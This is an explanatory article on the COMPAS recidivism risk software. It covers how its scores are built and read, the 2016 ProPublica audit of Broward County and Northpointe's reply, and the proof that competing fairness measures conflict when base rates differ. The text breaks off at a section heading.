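# The COMPAS Recidivism Case and the Use of Risk Scores to Judge Individuals

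## What COMPAS is and how a risk score is read

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is commercial software that courts, jails, prisons and probation departments in the United States use to rate how likely a person is to commit another crime. It combines a person's criminal record with answers to a questionnaire and returns scores from 1 to 10. Northpointe, the company that sells it, changed its name to equivant in 2017. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, reported that the software's mistakes disadvantaged Black defendants more than white ones. Northpointe disputed this, and COMPAS has been the standard example in debates about algorithmic fairness ever since. The case also raises the older question of whether we can know one person's chance of reoffending from the rate of reoffending in a group they belong to.

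### Origins and uses

Tim Brennan and Dave Wells founded Northpointe in 1989. Brennan was then a statistics professor at the University of Colorado. Wells ran a corrections program in Traverse City, Michigan, and had already built a system for classifying the prisoners in his jail. According to *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the ProPublica article that made the software famous, Brennan wanted to improve on the Level of Service Inventory, a leading Canadian risk questionnaire, and to create a tool that covered the major theories of why people commit crimes. Northpointe's manual, the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), dates the first version of COMPAS to 1998. The founders sold the company to Constellation Software, a Toronto conglomerate, in 2011.

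Because of Brennan's ambition, COMPAS has both risk scales, which predict what a person will do, and needs scales, which describe problems a probation officer might be able to address, such as drug use or unstable housing. Northpointe presented COMPAS as an aid to placing and supervising offenders, and Brennan later testified in a Wisconsin case that he had not designed it for sentencing. He said he had wanted to stay away from the courts and had softened on this only gradually.

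Agencies have nevertheless used COMPAS at nearly every stage of the criminal justice process. Broward County, Florida, adopted the scores in 2008 to help judges decide which defendants could await trial outside its crowded jails. New York State began a pilot with people on probation in 2001 and extended it to every probation department outside New York City by 2010. Wisconsin launched the software statewide in 2012, and Angwin and colleagues report that the state used it at each step from sentencing to parole. In *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026), Severson describes a New Mexico jail whose staff score everyone still in custody within 72 hours of admission and use the result to set a security level. Severson reports that hundreds of jurisdictions use COMPAS.

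A score that is useful at one of these stages may be misleading at another. Mark Boessenecker, a California judge who trains other judges to use risk assessments, told ProPublica that a man who had molested a child every day for a year could come out as low risk because he probably had a job, while a homeless drunk would look high risk. He thought the risk factors were more useful for setting probation conditions than for deciding who belongs in prison.

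### From answers to a raw score

Northpointe compares its method to car insurance, where an insurer looks at which kinds of drivers had accidents in the past and charges a new customer accordingly. Its *COMPAS Risk & Need Assessment System* (2012), a set of answers to questions from agencies, describes how the company built the general recidivism scale. The company took a sample of people whom officials had assessed before sentencing or at the start of probation, and recorded whether police arrested each of them again, for a misdemeanor or a felony, within two years of the assessment. Statisticians then looked for facts about people that were associated with a new arrest, and weighted each fact by the strength of that association.

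Scoring a new person is then simple arithmetic. The software multiplies each fact by its weight and adds up the results. The sum is the raw score. Northpointe has published which facts go in:

- For general recidivism, the main factors are prior criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency.
- For violent recidivism, they are current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of noncompliance (with probation or parole, for instance), and problems with work and education.

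The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* even prints the formula for the violent scale, with a letter where each weight should be. Written out with a separate weight for each term, it is:

raw score = −(w₁ × age) − (w₂ × age at first arrest) + (w₃ × history of violence) + (w₄ × work and education problems) + (w₅ × history of noncompliance)

The minus signs mean that older people, and people whose first arrest came late, score lower. Age has a large effect. Northpointe gives the hypothetical case of a man of 51 with five past arrests for assault and other violent or weapons offenses, whose first arrest came at 33 and who has always complied with supervision. His score falls in decile 3, which is low. If he were 25 and his first arrest had come at 16, it would fall in decile 8, which is high. The score leaves out the current offense because Northpointe found that it did not help predict violence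 in general.

The number of inputs has caused some confusion. Angwin and colleagues describe a set of scores derived from 137 questions, including whether a parent ever went to prison and whether "a hungry person has a right to steal." In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a 2018 reply to a critical paper, equivant objected that most of the 137 questions concern needs and that the risk assessment has only six inputs. Part of the gap arises because one input can combine many questions. For example, history of violence is a scale of nine items, and work and education problems is a scale of eleven.

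COMPAS does not ask about race, but some of the things it does ask about differ on average between racial groups. Brennan told ProPublica that it is hard to build a score without items that can be correlated with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that leaving them out reduces accuracy. The weights are a trade secret, so a defendant can learn which facts entered the score but not how much each one counted.

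### Why an 8 is not 80 percent

A raw score has no natural unit, so a score of 0.3 means little by itself. The software therefore converts it to a decile by comparing it with the scores of a norm group. Northpointe ranked the members of this group from the lowest raw score to the highest and divided them into ten parts of roughly equal size. A person's decile is the number of the part into which their raw score would fall. In Northpointe's national norm group of 7,381 people, raw scores for general recidivism ran from about −2.8 to 1.9. On the published cut-points for that group, the seventh part ends at 0.2 and the eighth at 0.4, so a raw score of 0.3 becomes an 8.

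An 8 therefore means that the person scored above roughly 70 percent of the comparison group. It does not mean an 80 percent chance of reoffending, or any other particular chance. If only 5 people in a comparison group of 100 will reoffend, the ten with the highest raw scores still get a 10, and at least five of those ten will not reoffend. The deciles also cover unequal ranges of raw scores. In Northpointe's comparison group, the first decile spans about one and a half points and the eighth spans a fifth of a point, so a 7 and an 8 may have nearly the same raw score.

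Northpointe tells users in the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* that decile scores "can only be interpreted in a relative sense," and that a low decile need not mean a low risk of violence if the comparison group is very violent. The agency chooses the group, and a different choice could change a person's decile even if nothing about the person changed. The 2012 version offered eight groups, four for men and four for women: prison or parole, jail, probation, and all of these combined. Wisconsin's corrections department had been using the combined group when it drafted its *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, which compared about 21,000 of the state's own assessments with Northpointe's group to choose a comparison group for future use.

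Groups given the same risk label can reoffend at quite different rates. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the technical companion to its article, estimated that 61 percent of the men whom COMPAS rated high risk in Broward County reoffended within two years, compared with 48 percent of the women.

Officials see the decile scores as bars on a chart marked with three bands: low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) and high (8 to 10). Agencies can move the cutoffs to suit their tolerance of risk. Northpointe suggests that a cautious rural community might start the high band for violence at 7, while a large city might start it at 9. Staff can also overrule the software, and Northpointe expects them to do so in 8 to 15 percent of cases. ProPublica merged the medium and high bands and called anyone with a score of 5 or more "higher risk," because Northpointe had written that supervisors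 take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. Most later work on the Broward data uses the same cutoff.

### The two-by-two table

Once a score has been cut into "low" and "higher," and two years have passed, every person falls into one of four boxes. Take 100 invented defendants:

| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk | 30 | 20 | 50 |
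| Rated low risk | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

In the Broward data, "reoffended" means a new arrest or charge within two years, so an innocent person who is arrested is recorded as reoffending, while a burglar who is never caught is not.

The *base rate* is the share of the whole group that reoffends (40 of 100, or 40 percent). The *false positive rate* is the share rated higher risk among those who did not reoffend (20 of 60, or 33 percent). The *false negative rate* is the share rated low risk among those who did reoffend (10 of 40, or 25 percent). The *positive predictive value* is the share who reoffended among those rated higher risk (30 of 50, or 60 percent).

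The 20 people in the upper right box were rated higher risk but did not reoffend. They are 33 percent of those who did not reoffend and 40 percent of those rated higher risk. Both figures are correct, and much of the dispute over COMPAS is about which denominator to use.

*Calibration*, in the strict sense, applies only to a tool that gives probabilities. Suppose the tool had given everyone in the upper row a 60 percent chance of reoffending and everyone in the lower row a 20 percent chance. It would be calibrated, because 30 of the 50 people in the upper row and 10 of the 50 in the lower row did reoffend. If it had given 90 and 80 percent, it would be badly calibrated, although it would still rank the upper row as higher risk. A decile is not a probability, so someone must attach a rate of reoffending to each decile before anyone can check calibration.

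The *AUC*, or area under the curve, measures only the ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, with ties counted as half. Of the 40 × 60 = 2,400 possible pairs here, the reoffender has the higher rating in 30 × 40 = 1,200 and the lower rating in 10 × 20 = 200, and the other 1,000 are ties. The AUC is therefore (1,200 + 500) ÷ 2,400, or about 0.71, and it would be the same for the badly calibrated tool. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Northpointe counts 0.70 to 0.75 as moderate to strong accuracy, and the AUCs in the validation studies it lists in the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* range from 0.65 to 0.74.

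The remaining terms compare groups. Say that 60 of the 100 defendants come from one town and 40 from another:

| | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk, reoffended | 18 | 12 |
| Rated higher risk, did not reoffend | 12 | 8 |
| Rated low risk, reoffended | 6 | 4 |
| Rated low risk, did not reoffend | 24 | 16 |

*Predictive parity* means that the positive predictive value is the same in both groups, as it is here, since 18 of 30 and 12 of 20 are both 60 percent. *Error-rate balance* means that the groups have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The towns meet this condition too, because their false positive rates (12 of 36 and 8 of 24) are both one third and their false negative rates (6 of 24 and 4 of 16) are both one quarter. If the tool stated risks of 60 and 20 percent, as before, it would also be *calibrated within groups*, meaning calibrated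 in each town separately. Both invented towns have a base rate of 40 percent, whereas the base rates for Black and white defendants in Broward County differed.

None of these measures describes a single person. A judge who takes the 60 percent from the upper row as a defendant's probability is using the people in that row as his *reference class*, the group whose observed rate is used as his own chance. The defendant also belongs to other groups, such as people of his age or from his town, and their rates may be different. We cannot tell from the table whether any of these rates is his *individual probability*.

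### The case since 2016

- May 2016: ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, based on scores from Broward County in 2013 and 2014.
- July 2016: Northpointe answered with its own analysis of the data. In the same month the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided *State v. Loomis*, the appeal of a man whose sentencing judge had cited his COMPAS score.
- Autumn 2016: A rejoinder by outside researchers, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, rejected ProPublica's conclusion. The first proofs appeared that the two sides' measures of fairness generally cannot both be satisfied.
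- January 2017: Northpointe and two other justice software companies became equivant, as the company recounts in equivant's *Continuing The Success*.
- January 2018: A paper in the journal *Science Advances* compared COMPAS with untrained people and with a much simpler formula. The company disputed its account of the software.
- June 2019: *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reopened the question of how the journalists had put their dataset together.
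- January 2026: Severson completed a draft evaluation of COMPAS in the New Mexico jail, where it was still in use.
- December 2026: Michigan's corrections department, which had piloted COMPAS in 2006, was due to start testing a different system for predicting violence in its prisons, according to Cartwright in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (2026). The new system comes from a nonprofit called Recidiviz.

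## ProPublica's audit of Broward County and Northpointe's reply

Before 2016, few people outside the risk-assessment business had checked whether the tools treated racial groups alike. Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh, who reviewed 19 American tools in 2013, found that most had only one or two validation studies, often by the tool's developers. In a 2009 study, Northpointe reported that COMPAS was slightly less accurate for Black men than for white men (67 against 69 percent). A year later, researchers at Florida State University called its accuracy in Broward County "equivalent" across races. According to Angwin and colleagues, neither study examined whether the tool wrongly labeled one group as higher risk more often than the other, which the journalists set out to do.

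### Building the dataset

ProPublica chose Broward County because it is large, uses COMPAS when deciding on pretrial release, and is in a state with strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office provided the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. The journalists dropped assessments made at parole, probation and other stages, which left 11,757 people at the pretrial stage. Each had a score for general recidivism, one for violence and one for failing to appear in court. ProPublica analyzed the first two.

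The score data did not show what each person did next, so the journalists downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website, running up to April 1, 2016, and matched them to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth. Typing errors in some names and birth dates produced false matches. In a random sample of 400 cases, ProPublica found that 15 were wrong, an error rate of 3.75 percent, plus or minus 1.8 percentage points. Errors on this scale would make COMPAS look slightly less accurate than it is. They could create a racial gap only if they affected one group more than the other, and ProPublica did not report the error rate by race.

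The journalists then defined reoffending. They took the original case to be one with an arrest or charge within 30 days of the assessment, and removed people for whom they could find no such case. They counted a person as reoffending if a later offense led to a jail booking within two years, the period named in Northpointe's guide. They left out traffic tickets, some municipal violations, arrests for missing a court date, and new charges for crimes that predated the assessment, but included misdemeanors such as driving with an expired license. For violent reoffending, they used the FBI's list: murder, manslaughter, forcible rape, robbery and aggravated assault.

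Because this definition depends on arrests, a group that police watch more closely will have more recorded reoffending for the same conduct, and no one could detect this from the court files.

Finally, the journalists needed people they could follow for long enough. D-Lab's *Bias in the algorithm*, a rerun of the published code from Berkeley, shows the rule: keep anyone who reoffended within 730 days, and anyone whom the records covered for more than 730 days. That left 7,214 people, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 white. (A check in 2019 found that the journalists had let in too many reoffenders, which raises the base rates and positive predictive values below but not the false positive and false negative rates.)

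### The two tables

ProPublica made a table for each group, with scores of 5 and above as higher risk.

| Black defendants | Low risk | Higher risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Reoffended | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| Total | 1,522 | 2,174 | 3,696 |

| White defendants | Low risk | Higher risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
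| Reoffended | 461 | 505 | 966 |
| Total | 1,600 | 854 | 2,454 |

The top row gives the false positive rates. Of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, 805 (44.85 percent) had a higher-risk score. Of the 1,488 white defendants who did not reoffend, 349 (23.45 percent) had one. ProPublica's article rounded these rates to 44.9 and 23.5 percent.

The second row gives the false negative rates. COMPAS had rated 532 of the 1,901 Black reoffenders (28.0 percent) and 461 of the 966 white reoffenders (47.7 percent) as low risk. So among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk, and among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to have been rated low risk.

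Among defendants COMPAS rated higher risk, however, the reoffending rates were similar, at 63 percent for Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59 percent for white defendants (505 of 854). Northpointe would base its defense on the closeness of these positive predictive values.

The racial gap in errors does not depend on the exact sample. In ProPublica's smaller file of 6,172 people with complete case information, Responsibly's *Demo*, an independent rerun of the analysis, finds false positive rates of 42 percent for Black defendants and 22 percent for white defendants. The false negative rates are 28 and 50 percent, respectively. The gap arises because white defendants' scores cluster at the bottom of the scale, while Black defendants' scores are spread fairly evenly from 1 to 9. In the same file, 29 percent of white defendants scored 1, compared with 11 percent of Black defendants.

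ProPublica's article said COMPAS "correctly predicts recidivism 61 percent of the time." That figure is the positive predictive value for all races together, which covers only people with higher-risk scores. COMPAS was right about 2,035 of those 3,317 people. When low scores are also counted as predictions, it was right about 4,716 of all 7,214 people, or 65 percent. This overall accuracy was 64 percent for Black defendants and 67 percent for white defendants.

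### The regression behind "45 percent more likely"

Black defendants in the sample had longer records on average and were rearrested more often, which might have explained their higher scores without any effect of race. ProPublica tested this with a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor shifts the odds of an outcome when the others are held fixed. The outcome was a higher-risk score, and the factors were race, gender, age band, number of prior offenses, whether the charge was a misdemeanor or a felony, and whether the person reoffended within two years.

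The coefficient for being Black came out at 0.477. Coefficients in this kind of model are on a logarithmic scale, so the multiplier on the odds is e^0.477, or about 1.61. Odds are not probabilities, however, and ProPublica wanted a statement about probability. It therefore worked out the effect for a baseline defendant, a conversion that D-Lab's *Bias in the Data (Risk of Violent Recidivism Analysis)* reproduces in code. The baseline defendant is a white man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offenses, facing a felony charge, who does not reoffend. The steps are:

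- The model's constant is −1.526, so his odds of a higher-risk score are e^−1.526, or 0.217, which is a probability of 17.9 percent.
- For a Black man who is otherwise the same, the odds are 0.217 × 1.61, or 0.350, which is a probability of 25.9 percent.
- 25.9 ÷ 17.9 is 1.45, hence "45 percent more likely."

The 45 percent figure applies only to that kind of defendant, but the article presented it as if it applied to Black defendants in general. If the same two men had ten prior offenses each, the model's coefficient of 0.269 per prior offense would give the white man a 76 percent chance of a higher-risk score and the Black man an 84 percent chance, making him only 10 percent more likely to receive one. The odds ratio is 1.61 in both cases.

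The remaining effect of race is also hard to explain. COMPAS uses facts that are missing from ProPublica's regression, such as criminal associates and drug involvement, and the regression puts a man of 26 and a man of 44 in the same age band. Any difference between the groups in these respects would show up in the coefficient for race. The journalists could not separate these explanations because they had neither the weights nor most of the answers that went into each score.

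Northpointe complained that the regression was misspecified. Criminal justice researchers Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp made the complaint more pointedly in their rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They thought it odd to predict a score from a later arrest and suspected the journalists had confused their independent and dependent variables. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that the model was meant to test whether race and scores were related once other facts were held equal, not to forecast crime.

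That is a legitimate use of a regression. But ProPublica also offered it as proof that it had accounted for the groups' different base rates, and the critics have the stronger argument on this point. Whether someone reoffended is a crude measure of how risky he was. A man with a 60 percent chance of rearrest will quite often not be rearrested, and a group with more such men will have more of them among its non-reoffenders. Controlling for the outcome does not remove that difference. The regression compares the scores of people with the same outcome. Comparing false positive rates does the same, so the regression is not independent support for that comparison.

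### The violence score

ProPublica called COMPAS "remarkably unreliable" at forecasting violent crime because only 20 percent (389 of 1,986) of the people with higher-risk violence scores went on to commit a violent crime.

Only 736 of the 6,454 people in this part of the analysis committed a violent offense, a base rate of 11 percent. Among those with low scores, the rate was 8 percent. The people COMPAS flagged were about two and a half times as likely to commit a violent offense as those it did not flag, so the scores had some predictive value, though it was weak. Even with a perfect ranking, only 37 percent of the 1,986 people flagged would have been violent reoffenders, because there were only 736 to find.

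The cutoff also matters. Flores and colleagues kept the medium and high bands separate and used a smaller dataset, in which 17 percent of people overall and 45 percent of those in the high band reoffended violently.

ProPublica's racial comparison is better supported than its conclusion about accuracy. The violence score had a false positive rate of 38 percent for Black defendants and 18 percent for white defendants. The false negative rates were 38 and 63 percent, respectively, and the positive predictive values were 21 and 17 percent. ProPublica's regression estimated that a baseline defendant was 77 percent more likely to get a higher violence score if Black rather than white, a rise from about 10 percent to 17 percent.

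### What a false positive rate is a rate of

Northpointe published its reply on July 8, 2016, as a 37-page report by William Dieterich and colleagues, *COMPAS Risk Scales: Demonstrating Accuracy Equity and Predictive Parity*. In a summary on its website, equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the company "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias.

Northpointe's main argument was that practitioners cannot use the false positive rate, because it is calculated only among people who did not reoffend. A judge or probation officer assessing a new defendant knows his score but not whether he will reoffend, and so cannot tell whether the rate applies to him. Northpointe therefore called false positive and false negative rates "Model Errors" and dismissed them as "of no practical use to a practitioner." It preferred to measure the share of people with each risk label whose outcome did not match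 it, and called these shares "Target Population Errors." For higher-risk scores they are 37 percent for Black defendants and 41 percent for white ones, so by this measure COMPAS was wrong slightly more often about white defendants.

Northpointe also accused ProPublica of passing off one quantity as the other. The article's table had a row labeled "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend," with 23.5 percent for white defendants and 44.9 percent for African Americans. There are three groups this could be a percentage of:

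| Labeled higher risk but did not reoffend, as a share of: | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| All defendants | 805 of 3,696 (22%) | 349 of 2,454 (14%) |
| Those labeled higher risk | 805 of 2,174 (37%) | 349 of 854 (41%) |
| Those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |

ProPublica meant the last row. I suspect most readers thought it meant the middle row, where the racial difference is small and in the opposite direction.

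ProPublica replied that it had reported false positive rates all along, which is true of its methods page. But in its published answer to the company, ProPublica made the mistake it denied, writing that 45 percent of Black higher-risk defendants "were misclassified." The correct figure for that group is 37 percent, so Northpointe is right on this point.

Its argument about timing is weaker. A false positive rate doesn't help interpret one person's score, but it can help a county that is choosing a tool, or a defendant who wants to know how often the tool flags people like him who will stay out of trouble. In *Debating Algorithmic Fairness*, Hamilton (2019) found that Northpointe's scientists do not seem to have used the terms "Model Errors" and "Target Population Errors" before the dispute. Northpointe also evidently saw some use in these rates when they came out equal, since Hamilton found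 that its 2017 user guide cites similar error rates in a California county as evidence of "model error fairness."

### Different base rates

Northpointe attributed the unequal error rates to the groups' different rates of reoffending, which were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. It called the pattern "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups with different distributions of scores. If more people in one group have high scores, more of those who do not reoffend will have high scores too.

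Hamilton thinks Northpointe contradicted itself by saying in its report both that false positive rates are calculated without the base rate and that they rise with it. I think the two statements are compatible, though Northpointe could have worded them better.

A false positive rate covers only people who did not reoffend, but a group with more reoffenders will usually have riskier non-reoffenders too.

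ProPublica called the explanation "true, but not the whole story" and replied with another comparison. COMPAS had rated 59 percent of Black defendants as higher risk, although only 51 percent reoffended. It had rated 35 percent of white defendants as higher risk, although 39 percent reoffended. By this comparison, the software overestimated reoffending among Black defendants and underestimated it among white defendants.

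The numbers are correct, but they depend on the cutoff for a higher-risk label. In the smaller file of 6,172 people, raising the cutoff from 5 to 6 would flag 47 percent of Black defendants and 24 percent of white defendants, while 52 percent of all Black defendants and 39 percent of all white defendants reoffended. COMPAS would then seem to underestimate reoffending in both groups, though no scores had changed. A higher-risk label does not predict that a person will certainly reoffend, so the number of labels need not equal the number of reoffenders. Mathematicians proved within months that the two sides' measures generally must conflict when base rates differ.

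### Whether a score means the same thing for both groups

Flores and colleagues brought in a definition of bias from educational and psychological testing. A test is biased, under the professional standards of that field, if the same score goes with different outcomes in different groups. A difference in average scores is not enough. They kept only the Black and white defendants in the smaller file, 5,278 people, and compared rearrest rates within each band:

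| COMPAS band | Black defendants rearrested | White defendants rearrested |
|---|---|---|
| Low (1–4) | 35% | 29% |
| Medium (5–7) | 56% | 53% |
| High (8–10) | 75% | 73% |

They also ran a regression in the usual direction, predicting rearrest from the score. With only age and gender held fixed, the odds of rearrest were 1.45 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. When they added the decile score to the model, the ratio fell to 1.09, too close to 1 to count as a difference. Each extra decile multiplied the odds by 1.30, with about the same effect in both groups. This is good evidence that a given decile meant roughly the same chance of rearrest whatever the defendant's race.

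ProPublica disagreed, citing likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the factor by which a higher-risk label raises the odds that someone will reoffend, and it was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white ones. ProPublica concluded that a white defendant with a higher score "is more likely to recidivate" than a Black defendant with one, but its own tables show the opposite. The label raised the odds from 1.06 to 1.70 for Black defendants and from 0.65 to 1.45 for white defendants. The odds for white defendants rose by a larger factor, but they started lower and remained lower.

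ProPublica also drew evidence from a Cox model, which compares how quickly people in different categories reoffend. White defendants in the high band reoffended at 3.61 times the rate of white defendants in the low band, while the ratio for Black defendants was 2.99. The difference between the two ratios had a p-value of 0.0574, just above the customary threshold of 0.05. ProPublica called this "almost statistically significant" and concluded that the score performed differently by race. Flores and colleagues rightly objected that the threshold should be stricter for a sample of over 10,000 people. Northpointe also found overlapping time intervals in the data for the Cox model, and ProPublica conceded the error, which affected four of 10,985 people.

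Northpointe's claim of predictive parity is not exact either. Hamilton found that in the smaller file, Black defendants reoffended more often than white defendants with the same label, whether it was higher-risk or low-risk, and that both differences were statistically significant. Hamilton reads the low-risk result as a disparate impact on Black defendants, but it means that a low label, if anything, slightly understated their risk. This is partly because each label covers a range of scores. Of the white defendants labeled low-risk, 43 percent had the lowest possible score, compared with 27 percent of the Black defendants.

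The three analyses disagreed less about how well COMPAS ranked defendants by risk. Northpointe reported an AUC of 0.69 for each group, and Flores and colleagues found 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants. ProPublica's Cox model gave a similar measure of about 62 percent for both groups. They judged these figures by different standards. ProPublica quoted Northpointe's own rule of thumb that satisfactory accuracy starts at 0.70, while Flores and colleagues used a scale that counts 0.71, their AUC for all defendants combined, as a large effect.

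Equal AUCs do not refute the charge of unequal errors, however, because the AUC summarizes performance at every possible cutoff and officials see the results of only one. At a cutoff of 5, COMPAS flagged 72 percent of Black defendants who reoffended and 45 percent of those who did not. For white defendants, the figures were 52 percent and 23 percent. Both pairs of rates can lie on nearly the same ROC curve. ProPublica complained that Northpointe had smoothed its curves and so hidden differences between the groups. That criticism is fair for a score with only ten values, but minor. Hamilton raised the stronger objection that the curve consists entirely of the error rates Northpointe had declared useless.

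### The cutoff and the setting

Northpointe said that ProPublica had inflated the false positive rate by merging the medium and high bands. With a stricter cutoff that counted only scores of 8 to 10, ProPublica got false positive rates of 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants. It called the disparity "starker," since the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate had risen from about two to three. The gap in percentage points, however, had fallen by about half, from 21 to 11. Flores and colleagues got 14 and 5 percent in the smaller file and described the pattern as "somewhat different." The stricter cutoff also misses many more reoffenders, including 62 percent of Black reoffenders and 80 percent of white reoffenders. Northpointe was right that merging the bands raised the false positive rates, but the racial gap remained at every cutoff either side tried.

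Flores and colleagues objected to having a cutoff at all. They argued that COMPAS estimates how likely people in a band are to reoffend, much as an insurer estimates the chance of an accident, and that an insurer is not wrong each time a risky driver gets home safely. ProPublica's data editor, Jeff Larson, answered this in an online exchange with a data scientist, abegong (2016), writing that officials pick a threshold and defendants above it face more consequences. Both descriptions are accurate, because COMPAS gives a graded score that officials use in making a yes-or-no decision about release from jail.

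Flores and colleagues also argued that ProPublica had tested the tool on the wrong people. Northpointe had developed the recidivism scales for people on probation or other supervision after their cases were decided, and a pretrial tool should mainly predict whether someone will miss court, which ProPublica did not count. This is a reasonable complaint, but it applies at least as much to Broward County, which was giving judges these scores at pretrial hearings. An audit of a tool in use has to test it as it is actually used. ProPublica's results may not carry over to probation departments, and Flores and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew how far their own findings would apply elsewhere. They also noted that they had measured only new arrests and that their paper had not been through blind peer review.

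Northpointe said Broward might have used more than one norm group, which would shift the line between low and medium risk. ProPublica replied that it had used the labels the defendants actually received. Those are the right labels for a study of how the tool treated people.

### What ProPublica meant by bias

In its answer to the company, ProPublica conceded very little about the numbers and shifted the argument to whose point of view should count. It quoted Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, who said that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from a defendant's. Judges want to know what a score means, while defendants who will not reoffend want to know their chance of getting a high one.

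This stated the case better than the original article had, but it still did not define "bias." In the exchange with Larson, abegong asked whether ProPublica was claiming that COMPAS was statistically biased or unfair in some other sense, and said that the two sides were "talking past each other." Larson told him to take a closer look at the published articles.

The audit could not establish whether high scores kept defendants in jail longer. ProPublica found that higher scores went with slightly longer stays in jail before trial, and Responsibly's rerun puts the correlation at 0.21. But Angwin and colleagues pointed out that people with high scores may also be poorer and so less able to pay for their release. John Hurley, the judge who handled most of the county's pretrial release hearings, told them that the scores had helped when he was new to the job but that he had not relied on COMPAS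 "in a couple years." The court files show that 805 Black defendants had higher-risk scores and did not reoffend, but not how many of them stayed in jail longer because of their scores.

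## Why the two measures of fairness cannot both be equal

Northpointe blamed the unequal error rates on unequal base rates but did not prove that unequal base rates must lead to unequal error rates. Later proofs showed that they must, except in a few special cases, if a score means the same thing for both groups. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) traces such conflicts to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers showed that several definitions of a fair educational or employment test could not all hold at once.

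### Chouldechova's identity

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives an equation relating the false positive rate (FPR), the false negative rate (FNR), the positive predictive value (PPV) and the base rate. For a group of N people with base rate p, the equation follows from the two-by-two table of predictions and outcomes.

1. In this group, pN people reoffend and (1 − p)N do not.
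2. The tool rates some reoffenders low risk, and their share is the FNR. It therefore rates (1 − FNR) × pN reoffenders higher risk.
3. Among people rated higher risk, a share PPV reoffends and a share 1 − PPV does not. For every reoffender with that label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV people who have it and do not reoffend. The number of false positives is therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR) × pN.
4. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

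FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The first factor is the odds of reoffending in the group, and the other two describe how the tool performs. If the tool has the same PPV and the same FNR in two groups, the last two factors are the same for both groups, so their false positive rates must differ in the same ratio as their odds of reoffending.

The Broward tables fit the equation, as they must:

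| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| p/(1 − p) | 1,901 ÷ 1,795 = 1.059 | 966 ÷ 1,488 = 0.649 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 805 ÷ 1,369 = 0.588 | 349 ÷ 505 = 0.691 |
| 1 − FNR | 1,369 ÷ 1,901 = 0.720 | 505 ÷ 966 = 0.523 |
| Product (FPR) | 805 ÷ 1,795 = 44.85% | 349 ÷ 1,488 = 23.45% |

The table also shows where the gap in false positive rates comes from. The rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants, which is the product of three factors. Black defendants' odds of reoffending were 1.63 times as high, and COMPAS flagged 1.38 times as large a share of Black reoffenders. The slightly higher PPV for Black defendants partly offset these differences, contributing a factor of 0.85.

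Different base rates account for much of the gap in false positive rates, but not all of it. ProPublica found a positive predictive value of 61.35 percent and a false negative rate of 37.4 percent for defendants of all races together. If COMPAS had had these same values in both groups, and each group had kept its own base rate, the false positive rate would still have been about 42 percent for Black defendants and about 26 percent for white defendants, a gap of 16 points instead of 21.

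A designer could choose to equalize a different pair of measures, and the third would then have to differ. Using the overall Broward rates each time, the equation gives:

| Equal in both groups | Left unequal | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV (61%) and FNR (37%) | FPR | 42% | 26% |
| PPV (61%) and FPR (32%) | FNR | 52% | 21% |
| FPR (32%) and FNR (37%) | PPV | 67% | 56% |

In the second row, the tool would miss more than half of Black reoffenders but only a fifth of white reoffenders, which reverses the pattern ProPublica found. In the third row, the disparity ProPublica criticized would disappear, but 67 percent of Black defendants labeled higher-risk would reoffend, compared with 56 percent of white defendants given the same label. A judge who knew this would have a reason to interpret the label differently depending on a defendant's race.

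The equation allows an exception when everyone labeled higher risk reoffends. PPV is then 100 percent, the middle factor is zero, and both groups have a false positive rate of zero whatever their base rates. The tool could also miss the same share of reoffenders in each group. No recidivism tool is close to that accurate, and even then, people rated low risk would reoffend at different rates in the two groups.

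Chouldechova then examined how unequal error rates would affect punishment. In her simplest model, everyone rated higher risk gets the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. The average difference in penalty between Black and white people who do not reoffend is then the gap between the minimum and maximum penalties, multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the maximum were 12 months longer than the minimum, the Broward rates would give the average Black non-reoffender about two and a half months more than the average white one. Broward judges did not follow such a rule, but the calculation shows how a tool with predictive parity can still lead to unequal penalties.

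### The theorem for scores

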